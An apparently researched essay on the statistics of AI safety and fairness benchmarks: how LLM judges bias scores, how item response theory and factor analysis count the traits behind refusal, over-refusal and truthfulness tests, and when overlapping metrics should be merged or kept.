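In one BBQ item, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must choose who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". The model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly and fails to recognize that the passage doesn't give the answer.

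Accuracy counts wrongly naming John the same as wrongly naming Maria. A model that picks among the three options at random is right a third of the time, and its mistakes name John and Maria equally often. A model that is right 90% of the time but names John whenever it is wrong has much higher accuracy, although only its mistakes show a consistent stereotype. BBQ also has a bias score, but developers report accuracy more often. Among 11 recent releases that Desai and colleagues checked, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

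The case for relabelling DecodingTrust-Fair is weaker. In this benchmark, a model uses details such as race, gender and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The benchmark measures the gap in selection rates, meaning the share of each group that the model predicts will earn more than that amount. If the groups' real incomes differ, even a perfect predictor will have a gap. Models with more knowledge of historical inequality may therefore score worse, which would explain why the benchmark's correlation with knowledge is negative. But someone who thinks selection rates should be equal could reasonably say that these models are more biased and that the benchmark is working. The relabelling statistic ignores the sign of the correlation, so it can't distinguish a test of knowledge from a test of a bias that grows with knowledge.

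An earlier factor analysis by other researchers had already linked BBQ accuracy to reasoning, but Desai and colleagues chose DecodingTrust-Fair because its correlations with knowledge stood out in the same data they then used for the test. Its p-value of 0.002 is therefore too low.

Neither test controls for general capability, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks could therefore correlate only because more capable models do better on both. The researchers suggest subtracting the part of each benchmark's scores that the first principal component predicts. Until someone does this, it is safer to say that BBQ accuracy tracks capability than that it measures reasoning in particular, especially since reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were indistinguishable.

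### What LLM judges respond to

Recent experiments show how judges could create method effects, mostly in tests where the judge compares the quality of two answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with features such as headings and bullet points. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four of the judges preferred markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people who rated 30 of the pairs, which is a small sample. The judges with a strong preference came from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so using judges from different companies for two benchmarks may not make their scores independent.

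Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges prefer longer answers. Soumik found that Llama 3.3 70B strongly preferred longer versions of the same answer (+0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12). In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges and found almost no correlation between length and verdict, including 0.001 for the same Llama model. Soumik's pairs should have been ties, so a judge had little except length to go on, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, which also differed in quality.

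A judge can also be consistently wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Spearman's correction for unreliability would not remove this position bias.

Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts from the same judge and found that the errors correlated at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. By the usual formula, k votes with an error correlation of ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, so five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

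Judges can also miss changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims to go beyond the evidence, for example by removing a "may" or changing "some" to "all". Three human annotators checked which edits really changed the claim. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as reordering a sentence, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They changed it after 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier and 21% of those that deleted a hedge. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of the edits that mattered. Most of the judges were their developers' smaller or faster models, so stronger judges might do better.

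Agreement with existing labels may not reveal a judge's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features such as length and punctuation. On four public datasets of paired answers, these predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore get part of its agreement score without understanding the answers.

Recognizing a refusal is much easier than comparing the quality of two answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude judge and a human annotator who couldn't see its labels had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.91 on whether 185 replies were refusals. Desai and colleagues regraded the responses from four benchmark suites with a second judge, and the difference between the format and concept coefficients stayed at 0.58. Grading errors therefore probably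 explain little of the grouping among refusal benchmarks. Whether models write a reply or choose an option could explain more, and researchers could test this by giving models the same harmful requests in both formats.

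## How many separate traits lie behind refusal and other safety scores?

Two benchmarks can correlate weakly because they measure different traits, or because they measure the same trait at different difficulties, like the very easy and very hard jailbreak tests mentioned earlier. Item response theory can help tell these cases apart because it estimates each question's difficulty separately from the trait. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and researchers have recently used it to count the traits behind safety benchmarks.

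### One item by hand

Desai and colleagues used a version in which items differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter version also gives each item a discrimination, a:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's latent trait, and a "pass" is a response the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. The difficulty b is the value of θ at which a model passes half the time. The discrimination a sets how quickly the chance of passing rises with θ near that point.

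Suppose a harmful request has difficulty b = 0.5 and discrimination a = 2. For a model with θ = 1.5, a(θ − b) = 2 × 1 = 2, so the chance of a refusal is 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.88. The table compares this request with one of the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5.

| Model's θ | Chance of refusal, a = 2 | Chance of refusal, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

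The model with the highest θ is about seven times as likely as the one with the lowest to refuse the first request, but only 1.6 times as likely to refuse the second. A refusal of the second request is therefore much weaker evidence about θ.

Software estimates θ, a and b by finding the values that best fit the whole table of passes and failures. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this formula with a single θ, which it calls a model's "latent safety ability". To allow for two traits, researchers replace a(θ − b) with a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d, where d sets how easy the item is. An item can then depend on either trait or on both.

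### Choosing the number of traits

Adding a trait gives the formula more freedom, so it should always fit the existing answers at least as well. Researchers therefore often compare how well formulas with different numbers of traits predict answers held back from the fitting, as Desai and colleagues did. A common measure is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to what happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.69. If the formula gave a refusal a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.13 if the model refused and 2.12 if it didn't.

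Two other criteria, AIC and BIC, use all the answers but penalize every extra parameter. BIC's penalty is usually larger, so it tends to favor fewer traits.

Researchers can also use factor analysis to check how many factors it takes to reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. In "parallel analysis", they keep a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data. These methods often give different answers.

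### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's θ separately for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every item.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
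| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned LLM |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Answering harmless requests | LLM judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text similarity |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match |
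| | Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely | String match |

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the θ estimates, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so a single "safety" trait describes these benchmarks poorly.

The evidence for a third factor is weaker. Adding one raised a standard fit index from 0.88 to 0.97, above the usual minimum of 0.95, but one form of parallel analysis supported only two factors. When the researchers fitted the formula directly to individual answers, BIC was also best with two traits. Predictions for held-out models improved with each added trait up to four, the most tested, but by smaller amounts. The researchers conclude that there are at least two traits, and describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern, not validated constructs.

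The percentages also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Four of the eight benchmarks belong to the refusal factor, and a suite with more truthfulness tests would divide the variance differently. Each of the other two factors depends largely on one moderate correlation, 0.52 for the truthfulness pair and 0.58 for the contextual-harm pair.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are the clearest case of redundancy, with θ estimates that correlate at 0.89. If the 134 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.85 to 0.92, which is a "moderate problem" on Rönkkö and Cho's scale. But many of the models come from the same families, so the real interval is probably wider. Using both benchmarks adds little when ranking models by how readily they refuse, though some of the agreement may come from their similar scoring methods.

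### A refusal test that groups with TruthfulQA

Do-Not-Answer is named as a refusal test, but it groups with TruthfulQA instead of HarmBench. Scoring methods could explain this, since they closely match the factors. All four refusal-strictness benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and both contextual-harm benchmarks search replies for set phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test whether the difference in scoring produced the factors.

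The scoring explanation is quite plausible for AdvBench. AdvBench rewards refusing harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but it groups with the only other benchmark that uses string matching. If some models refuse in words that string matching misses, they will score lower on both. The contextual-harm factor also correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65, so it could partly be the same trait measured with a different scoring method.

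It is less convincing for Do-Not-Answer, because a trained classifier labels that benchmark's replies, while TruthfulQA's scorer, BLEURT, measures how similar two texts are. Do-Not-Answer verdicts are also much more stable. When the same models answered again, the verdict changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items, compared with 25% of TruthfulQA items.

The content of the tests may also explain this. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, note that Do-Not-Answer's response categories include correcting a false premise as well as refusing. TruthfulQA also rewards models for rejecting misconceptions, so a model that knows more could do better on both. The "truthfulness" factor might even be general capability, which correlated at 0.81 with TruthfulQA in Ren and colleagues' panel. The eight benchmarks include no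 capability test that could rule this out. Adding MMLU would help, and grading all eight with one judge would test the scoring explanation.

### HELM Safety's combined score

Even if a suite covers several traits, its combined score may reflect only one of its tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, average the scores from BBQ, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest. The same two language models judge the replies on all of these except BBQ. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists these scores from November 2025:

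| Model | HarmBench | Other four tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.84 |

HarmBench has a fifth of the weight in the average score, but its correlation with that score is 0.995. If the five tests were unrelated and had equal spread, each would have a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. HarmBench also accounts for 0.12 of the 0.14 gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4. For these six models, the average is almost entirely a rescaled HarmBench score, because the other tests are so easy that they barely separate the models.

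### Several traits inside HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. It uses 81 models' answers from HELM Safety and counts an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the highest score. HarmBench has 199 "standard" items with direct harmful requests, 99 "contextual" items with harmful requests set in longer scenarios, and 100 items with requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

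The researchers hid 20% of the answers, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this with five different splits.

| Traits in the formula | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|
| One, with difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 |
| One, with difficulty only | 0.330 |
| One, with difficulty, discrimination and a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 |
| Two to ten, without assigning items to traits | 0.282–0.287 |
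| Three, for standard, contextual and copyright items | 0.258 |
| Seven, for subjects such as cybercrime | 0.255 |

Three named traits predicted clearly better than the best single trait in all five splits, so one trait is too few. Seven traits did only slightly better than three, so the right number remains uncertain.

A single trait still gives about five-sixths of the improvement in log-loss that three traits give. Predicting the overall pass rate of 67% for every answer would give a log-loss of about 0.63, and the best single trait lowers this to 0.322. HarmBench's overall score is therefore informative, even though it combines several traits.

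The 0.470 in the top row is suspicious, because it comes from a more flexible formula that includes the difficulty-only formula as a special case. The reported AIC values imply that the flexible formula also fitted the visible answers worse, which shouldn't happen if the software found a good fit. The case for several traits doesn't depend on this bad fit, because in the safer comparison, which uses difficulty only in both cases, three traits still reduce the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

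Copyright items measure the most clearly separate trait. It correlates at 0.45 with the standard trait and 0.60 with the contextual one, while those two correlate with each other at 0.785. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a text depends mostly on whether it memorized that text. A model that never memorized a song's lyrics can pass without any tendency to refuse.

In a follow-up, Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and compared one trait with two. The second trait lowered log-loss in all five splits, but only from 0.293 to 0.278 on average, which is like raising the typical probability given to the correct outcome from 74.6% to 75.7%. Both formulas also included discrimination, which apparently caused the bad fit on the full benchmark. They say the result doesn't establish two distinct constructs, and one trait seems a reasonable approximation for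 these items.

This may also reconcile the two studies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 296 HarmBench items, almost exactly the number of standard and contextual items combined in Stewart and colleagues' data, so they probably left out the copyright items. If so, the correlation of 0.89 with SORRY-Bench describes only the more uniform part of HarmBench.

### Differences between developers

If one trait explains every answer, models with the same θ should be equally likely to pass a given item, whoever built them. Psychologists call a violation of this differential item functioning. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models and found 13 items on which pass rates differed by developer among models with similar overall θ. When they matched models separately within the standard, contextual and copyright items, only one such item remained. A second statistical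 method found 17 such items with overall matching and two with separate matching.

Combining different traits in one score can create such differences. Suppose a benchmark has 300 ordinary harmful requests and 100 copyright requests. Developer X's models pass 90% of the ordinary requests and 60% of the copyright ones, while developer Y's pass 80% and 90%. Both pass 330 items in total, so they seem equally safe, yet Y's models do much better on the copyright items. That difference disappears if we compare only models with similar copyright scores.

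Matching this way can also hide real differences between developers, because the narrower θ comes from the same items the researchers are testing. Stewart and colleagues therefore don't claim that the developers' models behave alike. When they matched models by subject instead, two cybercrime items still differed.

These results apply to HELM's version of HarmBench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry, HELM gives the model each harmful request directly, while the original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different judge. Resistance to those attacks could have a different structure.

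### Refusal and over-refusal

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat over-refusal tests, which reward answering harmless requests, as measuring the refusal-strictness trait in reverse. Scores on one such test, OR-Bench-Hard, had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

Desai and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Using separate traits improved their predictions by 0.062 for pairs of a refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark, more than for any other pair of concepts. The gain was only 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks.

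But the shared-trait formula can't represent an inverse relationship between two benchmarks, because a higher θ always raises the chance of passing. Suppose one model refuses everything and another answers everything. The first passes every refusal item and fails every over-refusal item, and the second does the reverse. Giving either model a higher θ makes the predictions worse on one of the benchmarks. Separate traits predict every answer correctly, even though the models differ only in their willingness to refuse.

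Reverse-coding one benchmark, counting its passes as failures and its failures as passes, fixes this. Desai and colleagues did so for privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks before comparing them with capability tests, but they don't report doing so for refusal and over-refusal. The gain of 0.062 could therefore reflect either two traits or one trait with opposite ends. Their item-level data are public, so anyone can reverse the over-refusal answers and repeat the test. If the gain fell to about 0.02, one trait would describe the pair about as well as it describes two refusal benchmarks.

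Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' correlations don't show that the two kinds of test are interchangeable either. If both tests measured one trait accurately, the correlation would be close to −1. The correlations are −0.67 to −0.77, which means the tests share 45% to 59% of their variance. Each benchmark has hundreds of items, so random error probably explains little of the rest. The average correlation in Desai and colleagues' data is weaker, at −0.42. It was −0.51 among older models and −0.30 among newer ones, but with about 26 models in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

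Gupta and Tanwisuth use signal detection theory to separate two reasons why a model might refuse more harmful requests. It may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or simply more willing to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Then

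d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 98% | 50% | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| C | 98% | 16% | 3.0 | −0.5 |

Models B and C have the same score on a refusal benchmark, but B gets it mostly by refusing more requests of every kind. The difference shows up only on harmless requests, so a second refusal benchmark like SORRY-Bench could not distinguish the two models. An over-refusal test could, which makes it worth having alongside a refusal test even if both scores depend heavily on how strict a model is.

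The correlation between refusal and over-refusal scores also depends on how the tested models differ. If they differ only in strictness (c), as A and B nearly do, a better refusal score always comes with a worse over-refusal score, whereas both scores improve together if the models differ only in d′. A negative correlation is therefore evidence that strictness varies a lot among the models, not that the two scores must conflict.

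Gupta and Tanwisuth found large differences in both d′ and c across 13 models, which suggests that real models vary in more than strictness. The estimates for the three most advanced models are rough, since each answered only 28 to 30 requests. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. After they allowed for differences between models, the type of prompt accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% in d′. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing unsafe requests than when it emphasized answering. A developer could therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by changing the system prompt, without making the model better at recognizing harm. An over-refusal test would show that the model also refused more safe requests.

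## When is an overlapping metric worth keeping?

Whether to keep a metric that correlates strongly with another depends mainly on whether the overlap follows from their definitions or has only appeared among the models tested so far. Dropping all such metrics would make an evaluation suite shorter and cheaper, but it could also remove the only metric that would reveal a future problem.

### The case for removing duplicates

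Duplicates get extra weight in an average. Suppose a fairness index averages five gaps between groups, and three of them are the true positive gap under different names. That gap carries 60% of the score, but only a third once the auditor merges the three. Merging can change which system looks fairer, as with these two invented lenders (smaller gaps are fairer):

| Lender | True positive gap | False positive gap | Precision gap | Average, first gap counted three times | Average, each gap counted once |
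|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Unequal numbers of questions can have a similar effect. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A plain average over questions therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though law is not obviously a better sign of general intelligence.

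Overlapping metrics also get extra weight when passes and failures are counted. Majumder and colleagues report the share of their 26 metrics on which each dataset's model counts as unfair. Two of the 26 are versions of the same between-group coefficient of variation, and their medians are identical in all nine combinations of dataset and training method for which the paper lists them, so the share in effect counts one result twice.

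Duplicates can also look like independent confirmation. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that three tests built from the same source materials do not provide three independent pieces of evidence for a conclusion. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new benchmark, "IntelliBench", whose creators say it measures general intelligence because it correlates with older benchmarks said to measure it. All of these benchmarks might mainly reflect model size and the amount of training data. If the older benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation suggests that the new one doesn't either.

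A developer with several versions of one metric can report the most flattering one, such as the generalized entropy index when the model fails on the coefficient of variation. Majumder and colleagues suggest that when metrics in a cluster disagree, testers could choose one by which the model is fair and one by which it is unfair. This would prevent selective reporting, but for the entropy index and the coefficient of variation, it would make a difference in cutoffs look like a real conflict about the model.

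### Correlations can break when developers intervene

The argument for keeping a metric is strongest when its overlap with another is only empirical. Suppose two scores correlate at 0.9 because each consists of a shared part, which accounts for 90% of its variance, and a separate part. If a developer raises the first score only through its separate part, the second score won't change.

Majumder and colleagues' results include a possible example. Reweighing, one of their training methods, weights training examples by group and outcome to make the resulting model fairer. The table shows the median gaps for two metrics from the same cluster before and after reweighing.

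| Dataset | True positive gap, before | After | Selection-rate gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.273 | −0.004 | −0.264 | −0.049 |
| German credit | −0.077 | 0 | −0.164 | 0 |
| Heart disease | −0.106 | +0.130 | −0.356 | −0.289 |

On the first two datasets, reweighing shrank both gaps. The heart-disease model predicts which patients are healthy. Before reweighing, it correctly recognized healthy older patients less often than healthy younger ones. Afterwards it recognized the older ones more often than the younger ones, by a slightly larger margin. A tester who had kept only the selection-rate gap would have seen that gap shrink by about a fifth and missed this reversal.

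A third metric from the cluster would have been even more misleading. The average odds difference, in which opposite gaps can cancel, improved from −0.162 to −0.060. The version with absolute values improved only from 0.162 to 0.106.

The evidence is limited because the dataset has only 297 patients, and each median comes from 25 runs that reuse them. After reweighing, the middle half of the true positive gaps spanned 0.227, so some of the reversal may be noise. But the false negative gap, which went from +0.106 to −0.130, is equal in size and opposite in sign to the true positive gap under any training method, because the two rates sum to 1.

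Developers who train on a safety benchmark, or on similar prompts, can also raise its score without making the model safer. A correlated benchmark that they did not train on can then show whether the improvement is real. Sühr and colleagues accept that model rankings can be very stable, since image classifiers kept their order when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous benchmarks. But they add that rankings are stable only if the models were trained on the same data, which is rarely true of chatbots from different companies.

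Medical researchers have a related reason not to drop a measure based on correlation alone. In *Measuring clinical findings*, Fava, Sonino and Guidi (2025) note that two scales can correlate strongly because they share some content, while the items they don't share determine how well each detects a change in patients. Similarly, two refusal benchmarks might rank today's models identically, yet only one might detect the effect of a new safety method. But Fava and colleagues also want each measure to add unique information, and they warn that using many scales in the hope of missing nothing tends to produce inconsistent results.

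### Should measures of safety correlate at all?

Pruning by correlation also depends on how the construct relates to its indicators, the observable scores used to assess it. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, describe two models. In a reflective model, the construct causes the scores:

scoreᵢ = λᵢ × construct + errorᵢ

Melancholia causes both tiredness and low mood, so the two should correlate. Because both are signs of the same condition, dropping one from a scale shouldn't change what the scale measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats AI capabilities this way. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

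In a formative model, the scores make up the construct:

construct = γ₁ × score₁ + γ₂ × score₂ + … + remainder

Life stress is an example, with indicators such as divorce, job loss and a death in the family. These events needn't occur together, and a questionnaire that left out divorce would measure something different. The Apgar score for newborns, which combines heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color, is usually considered formative too. A baby with a dangerously slow heartbeat needs help whether or not heart rate usually correlates with the other signs.

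The usual psychometric checks can be harmful for formative models. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* reports an expert consensus that internal consistency, which Cronbach's alpha measures, is irrelevant to these models. *The validity of the diabetes self-management questionnaire (DSMQ) in Hungarian patients* warns that routine use of alpha or factor analysis can lead researchers to drop suitable items. It adds that correlations between formative items depend much more on the sample.

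The right model for "safety" depends on how broadly one defines it. A tendency to refuse direct requests for harmful instructions is plausibly reflective, because it should affect a model's answers to many different requests. Overall safety seems formative. An assistant that leaks its users' emails is unsafe even if it refuses every request for bomb instructions, and we have no reason to expect privacy and refusal to improve together. The two views have very different implications for pruning:

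| View of the construct | Two tests correlate strongly | Two tests correlate weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective | One may be able to replace the other | At least one may be a poor test, or too easy or hard |
| Formative | Both may still be necessary | Neither should be dropped for this reason |

Weak correlations can't settle which view is right, because they are compatible with both.

The formative view doesn't justify unlimited metrics either. In *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development*, Westgate and Gomez-Pomar (2017) argue for a formative model of scoring drug withdrawal in newborns because symptoms vary greatly between infants, but they also say that correlated items add needless time and complexity. Their objection to correlated items is reasonable when the items predict the same need for treatment. It is weaker for AI safety, where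 developers can change one behavior without changing another.

*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* discusses a 2011 argument by Jeffrey Edwards that "formative measurement models should be abandoned", partly because they mix different things and their meaning is unstable. For example, if one researcher weights income and education to predict life expectancy and another weights them to predict happiness, they get different measures that are both called "socioeconomic status". In response, the paper recommends naming one outcome, weighting each component by how well it predicts that outcome, and treating the result as a summary rather than a cause.

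This would improve many safety indices. The developers of a children's tutoring app and of an agent that handles company email should probably give privacy and harmful content different weights. But the approach requires data on the outcome, which developers don't have for a catastrophe that has never happened, so someone has to choose the weights by judgment. *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room* explains that the Apgar score gives its signs equal weight, although they are not equally important, because Virginia Apgar wanted doctors to be able to work it out easily.

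Averages of formative scores can also hide serious failures. A model that scores 100 on four safety tests and 40 on privacy has the same average, 88, as a model that scores 88 on all five. Avila and colleagues call this a cancellation effect. A minimum score for each test would prevent it.

### Reasons to show equivalent metrics

Even exact duplicates can be useful to readers. "The test misses 2% of cancers" and "the test detects 98% of cancers" give the same information, but the first makes it easier to see that cutting the miss rate to 1% would halve the number of missed cancers. Majumder and colleagues give cancer screening as a case where false negatives matter most. When a school uses software to find students who need help, the worse mistake is to predict that a struggling student will do well. This is a false positive because Majumder and colleagues count "will do well" as the positive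 prediction.

Auditors should check that the metrics really are equivalent. If a screening tool detects 98% of cancers in one group and 96% in another, the detection rates and the miss rates both differ by two percentage points. But the second group's detection rate is 0.98 times the first group's, while its miss rate is twice as high. Neither ratio determines the other, so auditors who choose between them are deciding which comparison matters.

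Duplicate metrics can also help find errors like the contradictory German credit verdicts. A program that checks whether the gaps in true positive and false negative rates add up to zero should calculate the two rates from separate counts. If it calculates one as 1 minus the other, the check can never fail. Even with separate counts, the check would miss an error that swaps the two groups in both gaps, because both would change sign and still add up to zero.

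A report can avoid counting two equivalent metrics twice by putting both on one line, such as "true positive gap −0.20 (false negative gap +0.20)", and giving them one weight and one verdict. If the metrics use different scales, as the entropy index and the coefficient of variation do, the auditor should convert the cutoff from one scale to the other.

### A decision rule

These considerations suggest different rules for definitional and empirical overlap:

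1. If anyone can calculate each metric from the other alone, count them once. Show the second version only if it helps readers or checks the code.
2. If the overlap is only empirical and the metrics concern different harms, keep both with separate minimum standards, however strongly they correlate.
3. If the overlap is only empirical and both metrics target the same behavior, keep measuring both but let them share one weight. Drop one only after they have moved together in models that developers trained to improve one of them, and repeat the comparison when training methods change.

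A metric that can be calculated from several others, such as the entropy index on a fixed test set, can stay as a summary. It shouldn't count as additional evidence if the report already includes those other metrics.

The refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose estimated traits correlate at 0.89, are a hard case. Running both is expensive, and the second adds little to a ranking of current models. But neither score follows from the other by definition, and the correlation comes from comparing existing models, not from training models on one benchmark and testing them on the other. Under the third rule, a developer should keep both for now and give them one shared weight.

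Suppose HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores both average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and correlate at 0.89. A new model scores 95 on HarmBench, so its predicted SORRY-Bench score is 80 + 0.89 × 15 ≈ 93, but it scores 82. Prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.89²) ≈ 4.6 points, so a shortfall of 11 points is unusually large. The developer may have trained on prompts similar to HarmBench's, or the two benchmarks' judges may score the new model's style of refusal differently.

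With the shared weight, these scores would average 88.5, which looks like a solid improvement and hides the disagreement. The developer should therefore report both scores and read some of the replies before claiming that the model is safer. If money is short, the developer could run SORRY-Bench only before major releases, which would save most of the cost and still leave a chance to catch the problem.

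## How can an evaluation suite check itself for duplicates?

An audit should test the possible reasons for an overlap one at a time. It should start by comparing the metrics' formulas, because this gives conclusive answers and needs no model scores.

1. Write every metric as a formula over recorded outcomes.
2. Look for equivalence and entailment.
3. Search for shared or near-identical test items.
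4. Compare correlations with a simulated baseline.
5. Correct them for unreliability.
6. Adjust them for general capability and scoring format.
7. Test whether each metric predicts an outside outcome beyond the others.
8. Merge, relabel, keep or drop.

Suppose a developer has scores on this invented suite for 40 chatbots, four from each of ten companies. For the first four metrics, a judge model labels every reply as a refusal or an answer.

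| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refusals ÷ 200 harmful requests |
| Attack success rate | Answers ÷ the same 200 requests |
| Balanced safety | Average of the refusal rate and the share of 100 harmless requests answered |
| Misuse resistance | Refusals ÷ 150 harmful requests from another benchmark |
| Truthfulness | Correct choices ÷ 300 multiple-choice questions |
| Privacy | Conversations without a leak ÷ 120 conversations |

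### Formulas

The judge has only two verdicts, so the attack success rate is 1 minus the refusal rate, and the auditor merges them. Balanced safety can be calculated from the refusal rate and the share of harmless requests answered, so the six metrics contain at most five independent quantities. The refusal rate alone isn't enough to calculate balanced safety, because two chatbots that both refuse 80% of harmful requests score 0.85 and 0.65 if they answer 90% and 50% of harmless ones.

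Checking formulas can also reveal less obvious duplicates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends a "calibrated frequency", which multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often real users make such requests. This helps compare kinds of harm, but within one kind, every model's score is multiplied by the same number, so the metric ranks models exactly as the refusal rate does.

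Recomputing their example also turns up an error. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism, leaving 19.4% that it did not refuse. These requests make up 0.79% of real queries, so the calibrated frequency is 0.194 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015, but the published value is 0.0115. For sexual content the formula gives 0.0090, but the published value is 0.0012, so the table puts the two categories in the wrong order.

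### Shared test items

The auditor first looks for items that match exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and can then use embeddings to find reworded items. A person then reviews pairs above some similarity cut-off and decides whether the two items mean the same thing.

Copying is common in safety benchmarks. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts, and according to *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), 45% came from AdvBench and a source shared with HarmBench. A developer who reports all three benchmarks therefore repeats some questions. By contrast, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared its 1,500 over-refusal requests with a validation set of 1,187 prompts and found no exact matches and no pairs with a similarity of 0.85 or more.

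There is no agreed similarity cut-off for calling two items near-identical. *Intent Laundering* (2026) therefore uses the math benchmark GSM8K as a baseline, and reports much more duplication in safety datasets. At a cut-off of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's items were near-identical to others. Near-duplicates also make a benchmark look more reliable than it is, which distorts the later correction for unreliability.

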